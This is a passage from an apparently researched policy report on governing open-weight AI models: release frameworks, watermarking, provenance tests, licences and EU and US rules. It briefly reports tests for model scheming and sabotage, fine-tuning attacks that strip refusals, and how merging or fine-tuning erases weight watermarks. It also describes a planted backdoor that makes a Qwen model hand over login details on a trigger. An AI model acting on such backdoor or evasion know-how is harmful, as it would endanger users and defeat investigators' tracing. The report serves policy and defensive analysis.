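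| FAR.AI | Hacking and weapons of mass destruction | Dangerous abilities that the company's own testers had failed to bring out |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested | Behaviour that could make other test results misleading |

Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the models to find out the worst they could do. After considering all the results, it concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

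Z.ai's model had unusually strong hacking skills, and delaying its release gave defenders time to prepare. Thinking Machines judged that its models added little to what attackers already had, so a delay would have protected people less. That reasoning would not justify releasing a future model well ahead of other open models. For such a model, Thinking Machines suggests monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders.

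### Splitting, locking and encrypting a model

Some researchers are looking for ways to give people part of a model, or a copy they can run only under certain conditions. Casper and colleagues don't count these as open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users couldn't run the complete model independently, but do consider them possible steps toward such a release.

In a split deployment, the developer keeps some of the network's layers on its own server and gives the user the rest. The user's computer runs its layers and sends the resulting numbers to the server, which runs the remaining layers and returns the output. The user can inspect and change a large part of the model, but the developer can refuse to run the layers it kept.

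This protection lasts only as long as the hidden layers stay secret. An attacker can try to reconstruct them or train a substitute that imitates them. Attackers can easily rebuild small hidden parts of small models. Nobody knows how much harder this becomes as models grow or developers hide a larger share of the layers, and researchers haven't measured how much it matters where the model is split.

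A split model is also slow. Each token of an answer requires an exchange between the user and the server. If an exchange adds 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer takes an extra 50 seconds. Most research on splitting has other aims, such as running large models on small devices or keeping users' data private, so it provides limited evidence on whether a developer could keep control.

Hardware locking makes a model run only on certified secure chips, which check that they are allowed to run it. This would prevent people from copying the file to any computer they liked. But developers and users would need specialised equipment, which smaller organisations may be unable to afford, and someone would have to maintain the certification system as models and chips changed. Tse and colleagues mention a related idea, in which a graphics processor holds the keys to encrypted weights and the model runs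 only after an authorised decryption step. Nobody has demonstrated such methods on a frontier model.

The third approach uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version shows the principle. If the secret key is 7 and encrypting a number means multiplying it by 7, then 3 becomes 21 and 4 becomes 28. Someone who doesn't know the key can add the encrypted numbers:

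21 + 28 = 49.

The owner of the key divides by 7 and gets 7, the sum of the original numbers. Real systems use much stronger encryption and can also multiply.

A developer could publish an encrypted model and keep the only means of encrypting inputs for it. Users would run the model on their own machines but would have to send every input to the developer first, so the developer could refuse dangerous requests. Users couldn't hold the decryption key, because it would also unlock the weights. They would lose the privacy and independence that attract many of them to open models.

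The main obstacle is model size. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters. The larger gpt-oss model has more than a thousand times as many. Casper and colleagues expect both hardware locking and homomorphic encryption to be useful in niche applications at best.

### One model through the zones

The two policies can lead to different decisions about the same model. In a hypothetical example, a developer has tested a model in biology and hacking on a scale from 0 to 100, and has chosen a yellow line and a red line for each. The model is far below the lines in every other area.

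| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Score with refusals in place | 12 | 50 |
| Worst-case score | 58 | 66 |
| Strongest existing open model | 60 | 61 |
| Best closed model | 72 | 90 |
| Yellow line for open weights | 55 | 60 |
| Red line for open weights | 75 | 80 |

With its refusals in place, the model scores below both yellow lines. Its worst-case scores are above them but below the red lines, so it would fall in the yellow zone of the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework. The developer should not yet publish the weights without restrictions.

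Under DeepSeek's policy, the model would be L1 in biology, because its score of 58 is below the strongest open model's 60. It would be L2 in hacking, so the developer would have to analyse the hacking risk and get approval, but it could leave the model's biology capabilities as they were. The two approaches give different results because DeepSeek's compares the model with models that are already available, while the other compares it with a danger level.

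Suppose the developer follows the framework and gives access to vetted biologists, who confirm that the modified model could help with a difficult step in making a known pathogen. The developer then pays for a second training run on filtered data. The new version's worst-case biology score falls to 41, which moves biology into the green zone.

Security companies meanwhile spend a month using the model to find and repair flaws. Its hacking score stays at 66, but the repairs make society more resilient, so the developer can justify a higher yellow line. If the developer raises the line from 60 to 65, the model stays in the yellow zone and the weights stay closed. If the developer raises it to 70, the model is in the green zone and the weights can be published. The framework provides no way to work out which number is right.

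A competitor's release could also change the outcome. If another company publishes an open model that scores 68 in hacking, this model becomes L1 under DeepSeek's policy. It would then add less to what attackers can already do, but it would be just as capable of causing harm. If someone later finds a way to raise its hacking score to 82, it crosses the red line, and its weights may already be public by then.

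### What developers decide for themselves

In both approaches, the developer makes most of the important choices. It chooses the tests and comparison models, estimates how well society could cope, and decides how much uncertainty to accept. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that DeepSeek acknowledges its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an early-stage international discussion. 程 considers how to measure the safety margin an open question.

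The committee that oversees DeepSeek's policy has at least seven members, drawn from teams such as management, security, law and product development. DeepSeek may invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. The lawyers and security staff may help counter commercial pressure, but all the regular members work for the company that wants to release the model. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such safety promises when they conflict with business interests.

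DeepSeek has committed to publishing a model card with each release. The card is supposed to state which risk areas the company assessed, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain the reasons for the release. Outsiders can compare the card with their own tests, as CAISI did with the results DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro. But the company keeps its record of the safety margin internal, and outsiders who test the model only after its weights are out can't prevent a mistaken release.

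An outside evaluation before release is a stronger check if the testers have enough access and can publish their findings. Tse and colleagues want auditors to have the full weights and be able to examine the model's internal activity. They recommend an outside audit for any open release that surpasses the best closed models, but this recommendation is not binding.

DeepSeek has already commissioned one outside assessment, an evaluation of a version of V4 Pro that Concordia AI published on 25 November 2026. DeepSeek's policy also seems to draw on Concordia AI's ideas, since it lists the same five benefits of open weights in the same order as the framework. Concordia AI has more expertise in this area than most organisations, but it has written guidance with one leading Chinese developer and evaluated a model for another. A second evaluator without these ties would make the results more convincing.

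Published results from such checks are still rare. The Bulgarian article cites an October 2026 count in which the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies.

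## Tracing and limiting use after release

After releasing an open-weight model, a developer can no longer see how people use their own copies, but it can learn something from the text the model produces, the copies people put online and the incidents that victims or investigators report. These sources cover only part of the model's use, so the developer has to guess at the rest.

### Watermarks built into the weights

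A watermark is a pattern in text that readers don't notice but that someone with a secret key can detect. Most text watermarks are added while the model generates text. In a common scheme, the software uses the key to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens at each step, then makes the green ones slightly more likely.

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of

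√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 6.1.

A text with 80 green tokens out of 200 is almost five standard deviations above the average, which would hardly ever happen by chance. Short texts give weaker evidence. A text with 20 green tokens out of 50 has the same share but is only about 2.4 standard deviations above the average.

People who run an open model control the software that picks each token, so they can remove any watermarking done at that step. The developer has to put the watermark into the weights instead, usually by training the model to imitate a copy whose output is watermarked.

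Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, build on another method, GaussMark, which adds small random numbers to some of the weights and keeps those numbers as the key. To test a text, the developer works out how those weights would have to change to make the text more likely, then measures how closely that change matches the key:

ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ ÷ (σ × ‖g‖).

Here ξ is the key, σ is the typical size of its numbers, and g is the direction of change that would make the text more likely under the original model. If the text is unrelated to the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution, so the developer can set the false alarm rate by choosing a threshold. A threshold of 2.33 gives a rate of 1%. MarkTune then trains the model further, rewarding it for text with a high ψ and penalising poor writing. Zhao and colleagues report that this makes the watermark almost as easy to detect as those added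 while the text is being generated.

A watermark in the weights can disappear when someone changes the weights. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, watermarked Llama 2 7B, modified it in common ways and had each version write 100 texts of 200 tokens. The table gives the share of texts they detected when they allowed false alarms on 5% of unmarked text:

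| Change to the model | Green-token watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Storing each weight in 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Removing half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Merging equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Merging with 90% of the unmarked original | 4% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |
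| Fine-tuning all weights on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |

Compression is meant to leave a model's behaviour unchanged, so it preserves the watermark. Fine-tuning can erase the watermark, and so can merging, which combines the weights of two or more models. The 4% result is no better than chance, since the test flags about 5% of unmarked texts.

Longer watermark training helped somewhat. In a small GPT-2 model, training on 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million raised detection from 73% to 84% after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text. That much training would be expensive for a large model.

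*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a model weakens its watermark most in text on the subject of the fine-tuning. Detection fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on that subject, and to between 28% and 40% on others, with false alarms limited to 1%. A propaganda group that fine-tuned a model on its own posts would therefore probably weaken the watermark most in the text that investigators wanted to trace.

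Their remedy resembles TAR, the defence that trains a model against simulated attacks. At each training step, they merge the watermarked weights θ with the original weights θ₀:

merged weights = α · θ + (1 − α) · θ₀.

They then adjust θ so that the merged model still produces the watermark. For one common merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points and by as much as 51. Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models, so the improvement matters even if nobody is trying to remove the watermark.

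A watermark can help trace text to a model when people run the model as published or only compress it. It doesn't identify the person, and it does little against someone who deliberately retrains the model or chooses one without a watermark.

### Inferring a model's ancestry

Investigators who have a model's weights can compare them with those of known models. Training involves a lot of chance, such as the order of the examples, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the copy remains recognisably similar to its parent.

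*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calculates how unlikely the similarity between two models would be if they were unrelated. The researchers tested 21 models with the Llama 2 design, of which 12 were fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 and nine were trained independently. All 69 related pairs were far more alike than chance could plausibly explain. The method can also find which parts two models share, even when their designs differ.

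Unrelated models of the same design also develop some of the same structure. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) subtracts this common structure and compares what remains. On the paper's benchmarks, every fine-tuned, merged, pruned or compressed descendant scored higher than every unrelated model. The method also correctly identified three of ten public Llama 2 models as related and the other seven as unrelated.

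Their test works only on models with compatible designs, and it deliberately doesn't count distilled models as descendants. Distillation copies a model's outputs but none of its weights, so comparing weights couldn't settle the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable.

If a suspect model is available only through a service, investigators have to rely on its outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether those outputs match a possible parent's much more often than they match those of unrelated models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training data. Models memorize recent examples slightly better than earlier ones, so if a suspect assigns higher probability to a developer's later examples, it probably descends from that developer's model. This test needs no watermark, but the tester has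 to know the training order, which most developers keep private.

Ancestry tests could help a platform find undeclared copies of a model it has banned, or help investigators link a seized copy to a particular release. They can't find a copy that nobody has published or seized, or show who used a copy.

### False alarms among two million models

A test that works well on a few dozen models can produce thousands of false accusations on a large platform. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, collected records of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. Suppose that 2,000 of them contain copies of one dangerous model, and that a test detects 95% of these copies:

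| Rate of false alarms | Copies found | Unrelated models flagged | Share of flagged models that are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,900 | 21,408 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,900 | 2,141 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,900 | 2 | 99.9% |

At the first rate, a platform that automatically removed every flagged model would wrongly take down 11 models for each real copy. Searching for 100 dangerous models instead of one would produce 100 times as many false alarms, or about 214 even at the lowest rate. Comparing every model with every other would take 2.3 trillion comparisons and produce 2.3 million false alarms at that same lowest rate.

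A platform can reduce false positives by narrowing the search with a test that is cheap to run, then checking what remains with a different test and a human reviewer. Two tests that each wrongly flag 1 model in 1,000 would both wrongly flag 1 in a million, but only if their mistakes were unrelated.

Small experiments can't confirm such low error rates. The 21 models in *Independence Tests* form 210 pairs, 141 of them unrelated. Even a test that made no mistakes on the unrelated pairs could have an underlying false-alarm rate of about 2%. Confidence in a much lower rate has to come from the mathematics behind the test, which depends on assumptions about how people train models.

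Watermark tests can also flag human writing by mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a social network that checked a million posts written by people would flag 10,000 of them as machine-written.

### Proving how a model was trained

A developer may say that it filtered dangerous biology out of the training data but refuse to publish the data. Outsiders could still check the claim using a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

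The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a two-stage design called ZkAudit. In the first stage, the developer publishes commitments to the data and the weights, which are short codes that keep both secret but prevent the developer from changing either later. The developer also proves that training on the data produced the weights. In the second stage, auditors can request calculations on the hidden data and receive each answer with a proof that it is correct. They could ask, for example, how many documents contain words from a list of virology terms.

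The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce a proof. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a test with a small image-recognition network, in which the original computation took 1.5 seconds and the proof took 16.7. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, so if the same ratio of 11 to 1 applied, the proof would take about 23 million more. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that proving training is harder than proving a single answer, because the proof also has to cover how each step changed the weights and which examples the software picked at random.

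Some researchers therefore try to prove narrower claims. *ZKPROV* (2025) proposes a way to prove which dataset a developer used without revealing its contents. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says that proving a full training run would take too much computation for large language models, so it examines only the finished model. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations it covered took 131 seconds. But this approach has little use for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run the same test directly.

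Proofs of training help honest developers support their claims about how they trained a model. Someone who retrains a model for a crime can decline to provide a proof, and its absence would matter only if platforms or customers refused models without one.

### How restrictions on use disappear

Many developers attach conditions to their weights, such as a ban on using the model for surveillance. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 17.8% of the models it reviewed had custom licences with such conditions. Another 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy. The paper argues that standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 do not allow restrictions on use.

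The weights of the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 are published under Apache 2.0, but the Hugging Face page records that each person accepts a use policy before downloading them (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). The developers do not claim that their documents are legally sufficient. Anyone who gets the model from another person's copy may never see the policy.

Xu and colleagues measured how quickly such conditions vanish from public view. They started with 1,916 models that carried restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps, such as fine-tuning, merging or compression. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction roughly followed

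share after h steps = 2^(−h ÷ 1.31).

This gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Copying a model passes on its weights automatically, but the conditions carry over only if the person who publishes the copy restates them.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public records were complete and clear enough to show which restrictions applied. After one step, the records were sufficient for 38% of models. That share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 9% at the seventh, a distance the researchers call the "governance horizon". Restrictions in licences for ordinary software packages also weakened, but they did not collapse with distance in the same way.

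In simulations, requiring copies of a model to inherit its conditions of use helped only if platforms enforced the rule almost completely, because many model families have no stated conditions to inherit. Requiring all uploaders to state their conditions worked with moderate enforcement.

The study measures whether people can see a licence on the model page, not whether they follow it. The loss at the first step probably affects far more users than the loss at the seventh, because most people use models close to the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads were of models modified in two or more rounds.

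Even more conditions disappear when developers build a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written for AI models survived this step in 4.2% of cases, while *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) put the figure at 0.4%. By either count, very few applications pass the conditions on. Licences can restrain companies that fear lawsuits and give platforms grounds for removing a model, but they are unlikely to stop criminals.

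### Hosting platforms and cloud companies

Hosting platforms can label modified copies, make users accept terms before downloading, and remove models. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub automatically show the licences of the models and datasets behind each new release. This would help honest users who don't know where a model came from.

Removing a model works less well once other people have copied it, because the copies stay available. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that people had repackaged each original model without safeguards an average of 2.4 times, often under other accounts and in other formats. Some copies are on separate services such as Ollama, which distributes models that are easy to install.

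Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies, so a platform could remove many of the copies by acting against a few accounts. One of them had disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, by the time 10a Labs published its findings. Removal probably deters casual users who search only the largest sites, but anyone who has the files can upload them again.

Cloud companies rent out the chips needed to run or retrain large models. They know who pays and how much computing each customer uses, but not necessarily which model a customer runs. Casper and colleagues list identity checks among the non-technical ways to manage the risks of open models. Such checks could make it harder for an anonymous group to rent enough hardware for a leading model. They would not stop someone from running a gpt-oss model on their own graphics processor. A short fine-tuning run costing less than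 $100 would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary business use.

Inference providers, which run models for their customers, also receive the prompts and can ban abusers, but not all want to. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a version of a Mistral model without safeguards and sells access to uncensored models. A customer banned by another provider could switch to this company.

### Organisations that run the models

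Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes joint guidance that Microsoft and Nvidia published in October 2026 for organisations that run open-weight models on their own machines. The guidance's first recommendation is to "establish provenance before behavior", which means finding out where a model came from before testing what it does.

Organisations can use a cryptographic signature to check whether a model file has been altered. The developer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and check the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the check reveals any alteration. Under the guidance, organisations should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

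Testing a model's behaviour can't replace this check, because it can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery put one into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In a coding tool, the trigger made the model hand over a project's login details. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have seen nothing wrong. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

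A valid signature proves only that the file is the one its publisher signed. It doesn't show that the original was safe or that a legitimately fine-tuned copy descends from the model its publisher names. An ancestry test would be more useful for checking descent.

Microsoft and Nvidia also recommend filters on requests and answers, limits on who can use the model and how often, and human oversight. Organisations can update these controls faster than anyone can retrain and redistribute a model. They should also watch for newly reported flaws and for changes to the sites they download models from. Help Net Security adds that some older model files can run hidden code when a user opens them, and that a platform's automatic scan doesn't guarantee they are safe.

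These measures protect an organisation from tampered files and from customers or employees who misuse its system, but they have no effect on someone who downloads the same model to commit a crime.

### Indirect signals and incident reports

Researchers can also study public traces of use. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140 to 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before a surge in the number of such models and coincided with the growth of Ollama, a tool for running models locally, so ease of installation may matter more than how many models are available. The researchers classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, but one can't tell from the code how many people used them or whether anyone was harmed.

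Incident reports can connect a model to actual harm. A useful report would include the exact model and version, whether someone had modified it, and who was running it. Victims rarely know any of this. A person who receives a fraudulent message can report it but usually can't tell which model wrote it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that monitoring is weak even for AI systems in general. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three NIST workshops, which included about 200 outside experts, and NIST's review of 87 papers. The experts lacked trusted standards for what to measure and how. Some didn't know where to report harmful model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Incident databases use different criteria, and some experts complained that monitoring depends too heavily on what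 reaches the news.

Rao and colleagues also found that developers, hosts and application providers each see only part of what happens. Privacy laws and promises to customers can prevent them from sharing records. Open weights probably make this problem worse, because there may be no host and several people may have modified the model before it caused harm.

Better reporting would help developers improve their next model and warn people who use the current one. It can't prevent the first incident, and offenders have no reason to report themselves.

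### Defences outside the model

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses. For example, DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which Tse and colleagues count as part of a society's resilience. Screening could stop a novice who has detailed instructions from a modified model but has to order the DNA. It doesn't stop someone who buys from a company that doesn't screen orders, works in a laboratory that can make its own DNA, or already has the pathogen.

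Faster software updates can limit the damage from AI models used for hacking. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox, for example, depended on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. If that delay falls from two weeks to one day, an attacker has one day to build and use the attack.

Updates protect people only from flaws that someone has found and repaired, so they don't help against flaws that only the attacker knows about. They also don't protect hospitals and factories with old equipment that nobody can update.

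## What developers report and what laws require

Outsiders usually have to judge a developer's safeguards from its documentation. Developers have mostly decided for themselves what to include, though laws now require some of them to disclose more.

### What the documentation mentions

Casper and colleagues checked what developers disclose. In October 2025 they identified the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released general-purpose models that year, then took each one's most popular release. They searched the technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safeguard:

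| Safeguard | Model families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
| Tests of the model after tampering | 1 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Watermarks or other ways to trace the model | 0 |

Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences about training data for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft each wrote a paragraph, and IBM wrote a section for Granite 3.3. Some of these passages describe data for safety fine-tuning late in training rather than filtering of the pretraining data. Only OpenAI reported a tampering test, in its worst-case study of gpt-oss.

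Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video generators that people commonly use to make deepfakes. The developers of two mentioned choosing data for safety, and none mentioned any other safeguard. Yet the best-documented misuse of open models involves image generators.

The survey covers only what developers wrote, so it doesn't measure how well their safeguards work and may miss safeguards they used but didn't mention. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may not be using these methods, may not be documenting them, or may lack methods that work. The last explanation is plausible for tamper-resistant training, since outsiders have broken many such defences, but less plausible for staged release, which can be as simple as letting testers use the model first.

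Some developers disclosed more in 2026. Z.ai described its staged release of GLM-5.3, Thinking Machines reported fine-tuning Inkling to find its worst-case abilities, and DeepSeek promised a summary of safety results with each release. But nearly all the model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed fell short of their evaluation standards.

### The European Union's open-source exemption

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for providers of general-purpose models, including open models. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. Publishing weights for download counts as offering the model, even if the company is based outside the EU.

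The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists five basic duties for providers. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to produce either kind of documentation or appoint a representative. To qualify, they must let people use, change and share the model for free, and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

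A provider can lose the exemption by charging businesses for a licence, even if the model is free for everyone else. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that collecting personal data in return for access also counts as payment, unless the provider uses the data only for security. A developer could therefore probably keep the exemption while checking downloaders' identities to block attackers, but not if it also used their details for marketing.

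The exemption doesn't help close the gaps that Casper and colleagues found. The documentation for companies that build on a model must explain where the training data came from and how the developer selected it. Exempt providers don't have to supply this information, although anyone trying to judge a data filter would need it.

### Why the most capable models lose the exemption

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which are those with abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is not that capable. The Commission can also designate a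 model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

The Commission justifies the exemption by citing the research and transparency that open models make possible. Published weights can partly replace a technical file, because outsiders can examine the model themselves. They are no substitute for an assessment of how dangerous the model is, and publishing them makes any danger harder to contain.

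Computing power is a crude measure of danger. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours to train on H100 chips, each of which can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at a common training precision. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, the total would be

2.1 million × 3,600 × 10^15 = 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

If those hours include all the training that counts, gpt-oss is below the threshold, and the Act doesn't presume that it poses systemic risk. OpenAI was still worried enough to run its worst-case tests on the model.

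The threshold may also be too low for today's largest models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

### Duties before and after release

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories,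 but Meta declined to sign.

According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the Code acknowledges that developers have difficulty monitoring open models. It encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model.

A provider can meet some of the duties for models with systemic risk as well after release as before, while others depend on control that it has given up:

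| Duty | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | The provider can test modified copies and act on the results | It can go on testing, but can't withdraw a model that fails |
| Reduce serious risks | It can filter data, add safeguards, delay or cancel | It can warn users and publish a better version, which they may ignore |
| Track and report serious incidents | It can see incidents in its own trials | It can report only those it hears about |
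| Protect the model from theft and misuse | It can secure the weights | Nobody needs to steal the weights, but the provider can still protect its official download from alteration |
| Assign responsibility for risk within the company | Fully possible | Fully possible |

The last duty, from the Code's Commitment 8, is to assign responsibility for risk, which makes someone answerable for the decision to publish. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The provider must also give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

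Another rule, in force since 2 August 2026, requires synthetic content to carry a machine-readable mark. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that providers of generative AI systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December to comply. A company that runs an open model as a service can add the mark to everything the model produces, but someone who runs the weights privately can leave it out.

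### When a modifier becomes the provider

Thousands of people modify and republish open models, and the EU treats few of them as providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original amount is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

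The table shows how high these thresholds are, assuming that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour to rent. The last row is the longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which ran on slightly newer chips.

| Amount of further training | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the original training of gpt-oss-120b | 700,000 | $2.1 million |
| Substitute threshold, model with systemic risk | 2.3 million | $6.9 million |
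| Substitute threshold, other models | 23,000 | $69,000 |
| Attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model | 34 | $102 |

Gpt-oss-120b is 17 times as large as the model in that attack. An attack that took 17 times as long would still use less than a thousandth of the computing needed to make the attacker a provider. Merging two models takes almost no training. Someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the copy will therefore almost never become its provider under this test.

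The high threshold protects hospitals, universities and small companies that adapt models for harmless purposes. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that few current modifications are expected to reach it. But computing power is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's safety. Several modifiers could also change a model a great deal together while each stays below the threshold. If four companies in turn each added 30% of the original computing, they would more than double the total, but none would become a provider by this measure.

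The one-third threshold is only a guide, so the Commission could treat a smaller modification as significant in a particular case. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

If a modifier becomes a provider, the basic duties cover only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

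A modified copy below the threshold may have no provider of its own. The original developer still has duties for the model it published, including assessing the risks its use could create. If removing refusals is easy and predictable, a thorough assessment should cover it. But the developer can't test every copy that strangers make, and those strangers have no duties as providers. Prosecutors can still charge them if they break other laws, such as those against fraud or child abuse images.

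### European enforcement since August 2026

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

Models released before the rules took effect, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI published gpt-oss three days after the rules took effect, so the later deadline doesn't apply to it.

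The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, independent evaluations and how providers monitor models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

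A company with a hosted service can answer the question about monitoring with usage records, but the developer of an open model has no such records for private copies. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model, and it already has access to the weights if the model is open.

Fines and market restrictions can influence a company's next release and stop it from offering a model in the EU, but they can't remove the copies that people in the EU already have. Enforcement is harder against a foreign developer with no office, customers or representative in Europe. The evaluation unit is also small, with 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

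### The American review leaves out open models

US federal policy has favoured open weights, and the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) encouraged developers to publish them. On 3 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a way to test advanced models before release. Officials showed companies the resulting framework in August but did not plan to publish it.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Developers can give officials a model for a 30-day review, during which they limit employees' access, store the model securely and record who uses it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after their release.

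None of these measures depends on keeping the model closed afterwards. A developer could store an open model securely for 30 days while officials tested it, then publish the weights. Developers lose control of the weights only on publication, so that loss doesn't justify the exclusion of open models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models.

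The exclusion could treat similar models from one company differently. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is closed, but MacCarthy reports that the company plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If both had the abilities and risks that the framework describes, only version 1.1 would qualify for review.

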